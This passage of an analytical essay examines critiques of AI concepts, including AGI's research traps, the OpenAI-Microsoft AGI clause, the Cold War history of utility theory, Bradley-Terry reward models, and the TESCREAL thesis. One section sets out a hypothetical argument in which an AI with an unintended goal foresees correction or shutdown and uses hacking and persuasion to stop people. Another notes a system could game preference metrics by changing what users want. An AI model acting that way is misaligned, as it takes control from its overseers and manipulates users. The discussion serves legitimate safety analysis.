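| People expect AI to solve environmental problems, so they neglect to change how they live | Statements by AI leaders, and the old association of intelligence with mastery over nature | Signs that calling a technology intelligent weakens support for consuming less |
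| People worry too much about professionals' jobs and too little about AI's effects on marginalised groups | Books and headlines about lawyers and other professionals, and research on whom AI affects most | Signs that ideas about intelligence cause the difference in attention |
| People fear superintelligence because they associate intelligence with the right to rule | Aristotle's defence of slavery, fiction about robot uprisings, and a remark about who voices the fear | A comparison of people who do and do not make this association |

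The article by Hawking and his co-authors credits human intelligence with "everything that civilization has to offer". Cave shows that this view of history is contentious. In the eighteenth century, for example, people regarded hard work and thrift as the most important qualities, and even Galton thought that achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability. But a claim can be exaggerated without harming anyone.

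The hypothesis about diversity has the most direct support. Cave cites a 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, who found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields, including computer science, whose members think success depends on brilliance. He also cites a 2010 study by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, who found that managers favour men over equally good women more strongly in organisations that pride themselves on meritocracy. Neither study tested the concept of general intelligence or the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2015 comparison also cannot show on its own that valuing brilliance keeps women out, because the fields differ in other ways.

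If valuing brilliance keeps women out of computer science, it does so only because people also assume that men are more likely to be brilliant. That makes it misuse, and neither study tests whether excluding women helps explain why computer scientists value brilliance. Researchers could easily test a substitute for the word. A company could advertise the same job to some people as work for "brilliant minds" and to others as work for "skilled programmers", then compare who applied.

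Some of the other effects have simpler explanations. Newspapers may write about lawyers' jobs because lawyers buy newspapers. Cave was writing in 2020, and language models have since become able to do much professional work, so people now have a more obvious reason to worry about professionals' jobs. He also quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest voices about the dangers of superintelligence are "affluent white men", and suggests that they have most to lose if intelligence confers the right to rule. But such men are also overrepresented among AI researchers and technology executives, so they would be prominent in any debate about AI. A better test would be whether they worry more than other people who know as much about the subject.

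### Six traps for researchers

Some critics of AGI make no claim about race. According to Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, AGI is a bad choice of overall goal because it makes it harder for researchers to choose good ones. The paper, three of whose authors had also written *Unsocial Intelligence*, describes six "traps":

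- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts make it hard to say what an experiment was testing, so almost any result can seem to support the claim.
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it also involves political or ethical choices.
- Goal Lottery: researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives and not because of its merits. For example, they may chase top benchmark scores because high scores bring money and prestige.
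- Generality Debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term imitates "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts.
- Normalized Exclusion: people whom AI will affect, and experts in other fields, have little say in what researchers try to build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve more people in choosing them. They also consider the objection that researchers could avoid the traps by defining AGI better. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, for instance, make disagreements about the term more explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such solutions, but they answer that people adopt AGI as a goal largely because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals.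 They also think that the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition will not prevent hype.

Other replies are harder to answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the traps existed already and that AGI only makes them worse. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in work that has nothing to do with AGI, and a few companies would still own most of the computing power if nobody used the term. To find out how much AGI adds, someone would have to compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't, and see whether the first group has vaguer hypotheses or consults fewer outsiders. The paper gives many examples of bad practice but no such comparison.

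The alternative that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose may also fall into the first trap. They suggest that if the field must have one goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". Almost everyone can agree to that, but they will disagree about what benefits people at least as much as they disagree about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disagreements through inclusive, democratic discussion. That may be a good idea, but people could use the same process to decide what kind of AGI to build, or whether to build it.

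Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a stronger case for pluralism. They point out that the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades and for poor reasons. But a field that supports many goals can include AGI among them, so their case also protects researchers who want to build it. The paper is therefore more convincing as an argument against organising all of AI research around AGI than against the concept itself.

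Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also come close to making a claim about function. They write that interested parties attach utopian or dystopian hopes and fears to AGI in ways that support "their calls for more power and resources". These hopes and fears support such calls only with extra premises, such as that AGI is coming soon and that a particular company should build it. To show that supporting these calls is a function of the concept, they would need evidence that the resulting money and influence help keep the concept in use. A plausible feedback loop would be that companies promising AGI raise more money, hire more researchers and publish more papers about AGI, which leads other companies to make the same promise.

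### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used the word "AGI" to allocate money and rights. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft, its new investor, would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, Fortune (2025) reports. This gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

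OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was too vague to settle such a question. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The contract therefore used "AGI" for a different concept, since a program that only traded shares could in principle qualify, and a machine with every human mental ability could fail to qualify if competitors gave away something just as good.

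In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would retain its exclusive rights, and OpenAI stated that the two companies would keep sharing revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But Fortune notes that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if those models reached AGI. The companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that these terms still applied.

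Two months later, the companies replaced those terms with an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* attributes the figure to The Information, which cited a person familiar with the deal. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, described another revision in July, but the change in its headline was already part of the April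 deal.

While the clause lasted, it created a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI had arrived and Microsoft stood to gain if it had not, so outsiders had reason to be wary of what either company said about it. The contract caused this harm, since no definition of intelligence implies anything about Microsoft's rights. The April agreement replaced AGI with neutral terms, namely dates and a cap. That removed the conflict over declaring AGI, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft, and both companies are as powerful as before. The change should therefore satisfy people who objected to the clause because it distorted a scientific question, but not those who objected to the concentration of wealth and power.

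The change also makes it possible to test whether the contract helped keep the concept in use. If it did, OpenAI now has one less reason to talk about AGI. Researchers could count how often the company used the term in similar announcements before and after April 2026, and do the same for competitors that never had such a clause. If use fell at OpenAI but not elsewhere, the contract was probably part of the reason. If use didn't fall at OpenAI, other reasons must be enough to keep the concept in use, such as attracting investors or describing what the company's researchers are trying to build.

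## Applying the tests to utility and preference

Alignment researchers often describe what people want using the concepts of preference and utility. In decision theory, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, and a utility is a number that represents how highly someone ranks an option. Some historians trace the model of a rational agent who maximises utility to American military research during the Cold War. Critics can build the same kind of argument on this history as on eugenics, though the two have little to do with each other.

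### The Cold War history

Rational choice theory explains behaviour as an attempt to satisfy preferences. In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy*, Amadae (2003) argues that the theory grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. According to Foka-Kavalieraki's summary of the book in *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (2025), the theory was meant to improve military strategy, give the government a "decision technology" for social control at home, and defend the institutions of the free world against collectivist and authoritarian ideas.

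*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013) covers more of the human sciences and describes a campaign, from the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s, to work out what rationality should mean. *The historical contingency of rationality*, van Dongen's (2014) review of the book, explains that researchers looked for formal rules that would apply to any person in any situation, and that the military funded them lavishly. The mathematician John von Neumann was central to this work. He also advised the Air Force, and in 1954 his committee recommended developing long-range missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

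Reviewers and historians dispute parts of this story. A *Markets & Morality* review of *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* praises much of the book but finds its defence of the thesis incomplete. Van Dongen objects that Erickson and colleagues hardly explain why people expected game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to work in so many situations when it had so few practical successes. Van Dongen's tentative explanation is that military leaders liked the theory's early conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear knowledge and had lost his access to political leaders by 1950, while von Neumann told them largely what they already believed. If this explanation is right, military support for the theory is weak evidence that it is sound.

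Foka-Kavalieraki complains that both histories leave out the University of Chicago, whose economists developed a more empirical version of rational choice with little government money. The two groups were sometimes hostile to each other. In 1963 Ronald Coase, an economist in the Chicago tradition, proposed in a report for RAND that the government auction radio frequencies, and RAND suppressed the report. Members of the RAND tradition ranged politically from libertarians to socialists. But Foka-Kavalieraki goes too far in denying any connection between the two groups. According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, two early supporters of von Neumann's version of utility theory, worked at Chicago.

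The dates also limit what the Cold War can explain. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out their theory in 1944, before RAND existed. *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) traces expected utility back to the eighteenth century, and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure utility in 1926. Cold War funders did not invent the theory, though they may have helped it spread and influenced how people used it.

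Some economists also accepted the theory because of arguments. In spring 1950 Paul Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, but by 1952 he firmly supported the theory. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a summary of Moscati's research, recounts that Samuelson rejected several bad arguments in letters from Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak before a sentence in one of the letters persuaded him. His change of mind can't explain why the whole discipline accepted the theory, but it suggests that truth had some influence on the process.

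### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It has four axioms:

1. **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity:** if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
3. **Continuity:** if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B.
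4. **Independence:** if she likes B at least as much as A, she likes a lottery between B and C at least as much as a lottery between A and C, provided that the chance of C is the same in both.

If her preferences satisfy all four, we can give each outcome a utility so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

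The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. Amsterdam could equally be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would make Bangkok 4. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

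The theorem guarantees less than people sometimes assume. It does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that preferences that satisfy them are good, since a sadist's could satisfy all four. It does not allow comparisons of utility between people. Two travellers could have the same utilities for the three cities even if one loves Cardiff and the other dislikes all three but dislikes Cardiff least. It also does not show that utility is a quantity in the mind that causes choices. Like psychometric g, utility may be only a summary of a pattern.

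The proof's validity does not depend on who funded it, because a reader can check each step from the axioms to the conclusion. The axioms are assumptions, but people can also assess them without knowing their history. For example, one argument for the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which violates transitivity. If she starts with A and will pay a dollar for each swap to something she prefers, she will trade A for B, B for C, and C for A, and end up with A again and three dollars less.

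The theorem therefore holds whatever its history. The concept of utility is also valid if it means only a number that represents such orderly preferences.

### Whether the theorem describes people

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that violates independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. People choose between lotteries 1 and 2, then between lotteries 3 and 4.

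| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose lottery 2 because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. But many of the same people choose lottery 3 over lottery 4, since they will probably win nothing either way and the bigger prize seems worth a slightly higher risk.

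No set of utilities fits both choices. Let $0 have a utility of 0, and call the utilities of $2,400 and $2,500 *a* and *b*. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1 must have *a* > 0.33*b* + 0.66*a*, so 0.34*a* > 0.33*b*. If she also prefers lottery 3 to lottery 4, then 0.33*b* > 0.34*a*, which contradicts the first inequality. In each pair, tickets 35 to 100 give the same prize whichever lottery she picks, so by the independence axiom they should not affect her choice. Without those tickets, lottery 1 is the same as lottery 3, and lottery 2 is the same as lottery 4.

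Philosophers disagree about whether people whose preferences violate the independence axiom are making a mistake. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, identifies the apparent rationality of such preferences as a main part of the case against the axiom. Whether or not these people are mistaken, their choices count against the theorem as a description of how people choose, because an accurate description would include their mistakes. Anyone can repeat this test without knowing about the concept's history at RAND.

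*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists other departures from the theory. People's choices depend on the wording of the options, and people misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Some preferences are also incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she will probably be poor, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country should settle the matter, but it might not.

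The Chicago economist Gary Becker made the theory more flexible by allowing people's preferences to be altruistic, loyal or spiteful as well as selfish. That answers the complaint that the theory makes everyone an egoist, but it doesn't explain the Allais choices. A defender could explain those by treating "$0 after turning down a certain $2,400" as a different outcome from plain "$0". But if researchers can redescribe outcomes without limit, the theory can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

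Expected utility is therefore false as a general description of people. It may still be a useful approximation, and even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the broader assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. Researchers should use expected utility only where it predicts behaviour well, and they need experiments to find out where it does.

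### Choices that the mathematics leaves open

History is more likely to matter to the assumptions people add when they apply the theorem. They often treat preferences as a guide to welfare, take a single agent as the basic case, and leave out reasons and norms. The theorem requires none of these choices, so it is worth asking whether the Cold War made them seem natural.

For welfare, RAND may be the wrong place to look. Foka-Kavalieraki quotes Richard Posner, a judge in the Chicago tradition, who argued that courts should generally enforce what the parties to a contract intended, even if it looks inefficient. He thought that people who have put their own money into a deal are usually better judges of their interests than a court. This is a good argument against officials who think they know best, but it is weaker when someone is addicted or a company has manipulated the choice.

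Military strategy fits the single-agent model better. Van Dongen notes that American game theorists assumed the Soviets would follow the same logic as the Americans. Treating a country as one player with one set of preferences is convenient for a strategist, but it hides disagreements among its people. Game theory does study several agents at once, so the Cold War didn't make researchers ignore other people. But utilities are not comparable between people, so combining many people's preferences into one ranking requires a further principle of fairness.

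The omission of reasons and norms matches the history most closely, since van Dongen describes Cold War rationality as independent of context and empty of morality. Yet Ramsey had already represented people by their beliefs and desires in 1926. Mathematicians also have a technical motive for leaving reasons out, because a theorem with fewer assumptions covers more cases. To show that funders influenced the omission, a historian would need evidence such as a sponsor rejecting a model that included moral rules.

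Even with such evidence, the Cold War would not explain why the assumptions persist in AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the use of decision theory in research on AI's existential risks to the 2000s, two decades after the period that Erickson and colleagues describe. Alignment researchers may have adopted the model because AI research in general was moving toward it. Under the function test, a critic has to examine what purpose these assumptions serve for researchers now.

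### How choices become rewards

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rate chess players. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that someone chooses A is

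1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a larger difference in reward makes the better answer more likely to be chosen. The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, with two options and β = 1. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is its expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

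Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a medical question, and 75 choose A over B. The odds are 3:1, and the formula implies that A's reward is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Another 100 people compare B with C, and 80 choose B. Those odds are 4:1, so the difference is about 1.4. If C has a reward of 0, B has 1.4 and A has 2.5. The formula then predicts odds of 12:1 for A over C, so about 92 people in 100 should choose A, though nobody has compared the two.

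Such predictions make the method useful, because a developer can't ask people about every possible answer. But the scores leave out a lot:

- **Who disagrees.** Perhaps all 100 people were torn and leaned towards A. Or perhaps 75 firmly wanted A and 25 firmly wanted B. The difference is 1.1 in both cases, and a chatbot that maximises reward will give everyone A.
- **Why they chose.** People may have preferred A because it was more accurate or because it was more reassuring.
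- **Whether the answers are comparable.** A 50:50 split gives a difference of zero, whether people find two answers equally good or can't rank them at all.
- **Cycles.** If most people chose C over A, no three rewards would fit the results, and the reward model would have to settle for a compromise.

These faults closely match the assumptions that critics associate with the Cold War, but they follow from the formula's algebra, which would leave out people's reasons no matter who had invented it.

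### Preferences as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach "preferentist". It holds that people roughly maximise utility, that rational agents should maximise it, and that an AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or their combined preferences if it serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. Ranking A above B doesn't reveal which reasons and values produced the ranking, so an AI that learns only the ranking may generalise badly to new situations.

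They also reject the argument that advanced AI must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited. Gustafsson had used a money pump to defend completeness. Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Any behaviour, including doing nothing, can also count as maximising some utility function. The theorem therefore doesn't require anyone to build a machine that maximises utility.

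Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, instead of preferences, an AI should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A medical assistant, for example, might have to be honest with a patient who would rather hear good news.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes "thick models of value". These would record why people value something and how it relates to their other values, so that an AI could tell a lasting value from a craving or a passing fashion. A preference ranking that puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The paper also criticizes written principles, such as the constitutions some developers give their models. A vague rule against slurs, for instance, might lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority who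 are reclaiming a slur.

An obvious danger of this proposal is that someone has to decide which desires count as real values. Posner's argument applies here too, because a developer may be a worse judge of people's interests than those people are. Edelman and colleagues answer that economists already make such judgements when they exclude choices due to addiction or poor information. That is a fair reply to the claim that preferences are neutral, but it doesn't show that thick models will make the judgements well. Edelman and colleagues describe the models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

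*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while they use an AI. A system could therefore score well on a measure of satisfied preferences by changing what its users want. For example, a news app would score well if it made people angrier and then showed them the angry articles they now prefer.

The best defence of preferences is that they are a workable simplification, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. Reward functions are compact, and any richer model has to balance detail against the difficulty of learning and computing it. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long and give little guidance in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For example, a translation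 program can learn a lot from which of two sentences readers prefer, because the readers' reasons will seldom change what it should do.

Preferences are therefore an acceptable target for AI in narrow tasks where people have stable views and mostly agree. They are not enough for a general assistant that gives advice about health, work or relationships, because what would help often depends on the reasons behind a person's choice, and the assistant may influence the preferences its developer uses to judge it. Developers can keep using pairwise choices as evidence of what people want, but they also need to ask people for their reasons, record disagreements instead of averaging them, and set standards that the assistant must meet even when users would prefer otherwise.

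## Applying the tests to superintelligence, existential risk and alignment

Some critics extend the argument about eugenics to the concepts used to describe the dangers of AI. They say that "superintelligence" and "existential risk" come from movements that set out to improve the human species. "Alignment" is a useful comparison because few people object to its origins, yet researchers use it to mean several different things.

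### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Burden quotes his argument that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

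The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. His best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It could do this without hating people or thinking itself superior to them. When Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system could have a goal this pointless, he uses "intelligence" to mean "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general".

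Bostrom also wrote the standard definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft affects one person, who can recover. Genocide can destroy a whole people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. An existential risk is a global risk that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His list includes nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and a badly programmed superintelligence.

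### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI has its roots in eugenics. They connect the two through seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell "TESCREAL":

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism, which expects intelligence and order to expand without limit.
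- Singularitarianism: machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform the world.
- Cosmism: our descendants, including digital minds, should spread through the universe and remake it.
- Rationalism: a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

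*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. The first wave of eugenics began with Galton and aimed to improve people over many generations. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to do this within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the TESCREAL movements as part of this second wave, and AGI as those movements' attempt to create a superior being. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but say that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

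The paper's evidence for a common descent starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Globaia's digest of the paper also lists people who link the movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Ben Goertzel, who adopted the name AGI for his book, wanted to create a "transhuman AGI". A speaker in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* adds that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

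The evidence of discriminatory attitudes is more disturbing. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading members ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call them neo-eugenicists. In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres (2023) recalls finding an email that Bostrom wrote as a student in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised for the email in 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system that scored people's expected long-term value based partly on IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that someone with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

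Gebru and Torres also cite a passage from the paper in which Bostrom defined existential risk. His list of risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent ones, which also worried eugenicists. Bostrom played this risk down because IQ scores had been rising and he thought human evolution was too slow for it to matter before other developments overtook it. Still, the passage is the most direct evidence that an idea from eugenics reached a text that defines one of these concepts. But it is one item in a long list, and deleting it would leave the definition unchanged.

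### The replies

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label picks out something real. Marc Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to pause it indefinitely, but both assume that AI will do much to determine the future and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have a lot in common. But Brennan objects that Torres infers from these shared assumptions that everyone in the seven movements holds a single ideology. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

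Gebru and Torres could reply that hope for AGI and fear of it have the same effect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their thesis and argues that the threat of apocalypse has encouraged members of these movements to build AGI first. That may be true of people who founded AI companies because they didn't trust anyone else to do it safely. It isn't true of Yudkowsky, so the shared assumptions don't determine what someone will do about AI.

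Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks that AI might drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. According to Brennan, "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This goes too far, because people also disagree about how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, and that can determine whether they put more weight on a tiny chance of extinction or a certain harm today. But Brennan is right that nobody needs longtermism to worry about a danger that might kill people alive today.

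*Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a defence of longtermism, calls it "farcical" to claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics. It also concedes that the movement has racial and gender imbalances and that some of its proposals might worsen inequality. The concessions are fair, but the denial answers only part of the charge, because transhumanism could have inherited something from eugenics without being the same thing. To find out, a historian would have to examine what the Extropians of the 1980s took from Huxley besides the word "transhumanism".

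### Evidence about people and evidence about concepts

Some critics extend their criticism of these movements to the research that came out of them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports their view that the ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment. But most of the evidence concerns what particular people believed or did, so critics would need a further argument to use it against a concept.

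| Evidence | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley led the British Eugenics Society | An early transhumanist was a eugenicist | Whether Good or Bostrom took an assumption from him |
| Extropians ranked races in 1996 | Some leading members held racist views | Whether anyone must share those views to use the concept of superintelligence |
| An organisation tested a score based partly on IQ | Some effective altruists were willing to value people by IQ | Whether a machine could outperform people |
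| Billionaires funded the movements | Money may have helped these ideas spread | How dangerous advanced AI is |

The evidence still matters. Someone deciding whether to fund one of these organisations or let it advise a government has good reason to ask how its leaders think about race and human worth.

Agreement within these movements is also weaker evidence if money helped produce it. Jaiswal reports that current and former billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

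Other people had similar fears long before the Extropians. In 1863, two years before Galton published his first article on hereditary talent, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined that machines would come to treat us as we treat horses and dogs. In 1951, Turing warned that thinking machines would "outstrip our feeble powers" and might take control (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026, *Position*). These warnings show that people could arrive at the idea without belonging to any of the seven movements. They don't establish that the danger is real, because neither man had good evidence about how such machines would behave.

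### An argument about control that ranks nobody

According to *Whose Safety?*, the TESCREAL movements rely on "first-wave eugenicist conceptions of IQ and intelligence". If the concept of superintelligence also depended on those conceptions, it should be impossible to explain the danger of losing control without them. But we can write out the argument without even using the word "intelligence":

1. An AI system is better than the people who might try to stop it at certain tasks, such as breaking into computers, persuading others and making long-term plans.
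2. It pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. If people found out, they would correct it or shut it down, which would prevent it from reaching the goal.
4. The system can predict this, so it uses its abilities to stop them.
5. Those abilities are enough for it to succeed.
6. So people lose control of the system.

None of these steps ranks human beings or assumes that one general ability explains the system's performance, but several may be false. Burden points out that humans don't obviously act to maximise anything, and that it is unclear whether very capable AI systems would. If AI systems don't pursue goals consistently, steps 2 and 4 are in doubt. Step 5 may also fail if the system still needs people to run its power stations and repair its computers. None of these objections depends on Galton's role in the concept's history.

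It matters a great deal which tasks the system is good at, and a single score could hide this. A system with a mediocre average could be dangerous if it was brilliant at breaking into computers, while one with a high average might be easy to stop because it couldn't plan ahead. Jha and colleagues likewise describe the fear of a takeover as a fear of systems that are highly competent "on some set of tasks".

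Good's argument also needs less than his definition suggests. He defined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument used only its ability to design machines. A system could be superhuman at designing machines and poor at writing novels. To conclude that human intelligence would be left far behind in general, Good needed a further premise, that better designers would keep producing machines with broader abilities. Researchers can investigate this premise by watching what automated designers produce, but not by studying correlations between schoolchildren's test scores.

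Bostrom's definition compares people with one another, since the "best human brains" in a field are presumably those that do best in it. But it requires only comparisons within each field, such as a ranking of chess players by their results, and not an overall ranking of people, let alone a ranking of their worth. The argument also doesn't claim that the system would deserve to be in charge. Cave suggests that some people fear superintelligence because they associate intelligence with a right to rule, and he may be right about them. But someone who rejects that association can still worry about a system that takes control without any right to it.

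Superintelligence is therefore a valid concept if it means a system that would outperform people at specified tasks, whether or not anyone builds one. The TESCREAL evidence is no reason to drop it. That evidence is more relevant to the claim that we should build machines to be our successors and not our tools, which Globaia's digest attributes to Goertzel's plans for AGI. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain why the successors would be better than us. Answering only that they would be more intelligent repeats the old assumption that intelligence determines worth.

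### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

A government can rename a technology without changing how anyone thinks about it. On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. A spam filter that an agency used to call AI therefore became "Super Intelligence" with the same abilities and legal status as before.

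This doesn't affect Good's argument or Bostrom's, but it makes them easier to misunderstand. If a federal survey found that most hospitals were using Super Intelligence, readers might think that machines had overtaken the best doctors, even if the hospitals had only installed scheduling software. A historian who counted the term in government documents would see a sudden rise in 2026 and might mistake it for a rise in concern about powerful AI. Writers can avoid the problem by describing the capability they mean, for example "a system that finds security flaws better than any human team".

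### Whose potential is at risk

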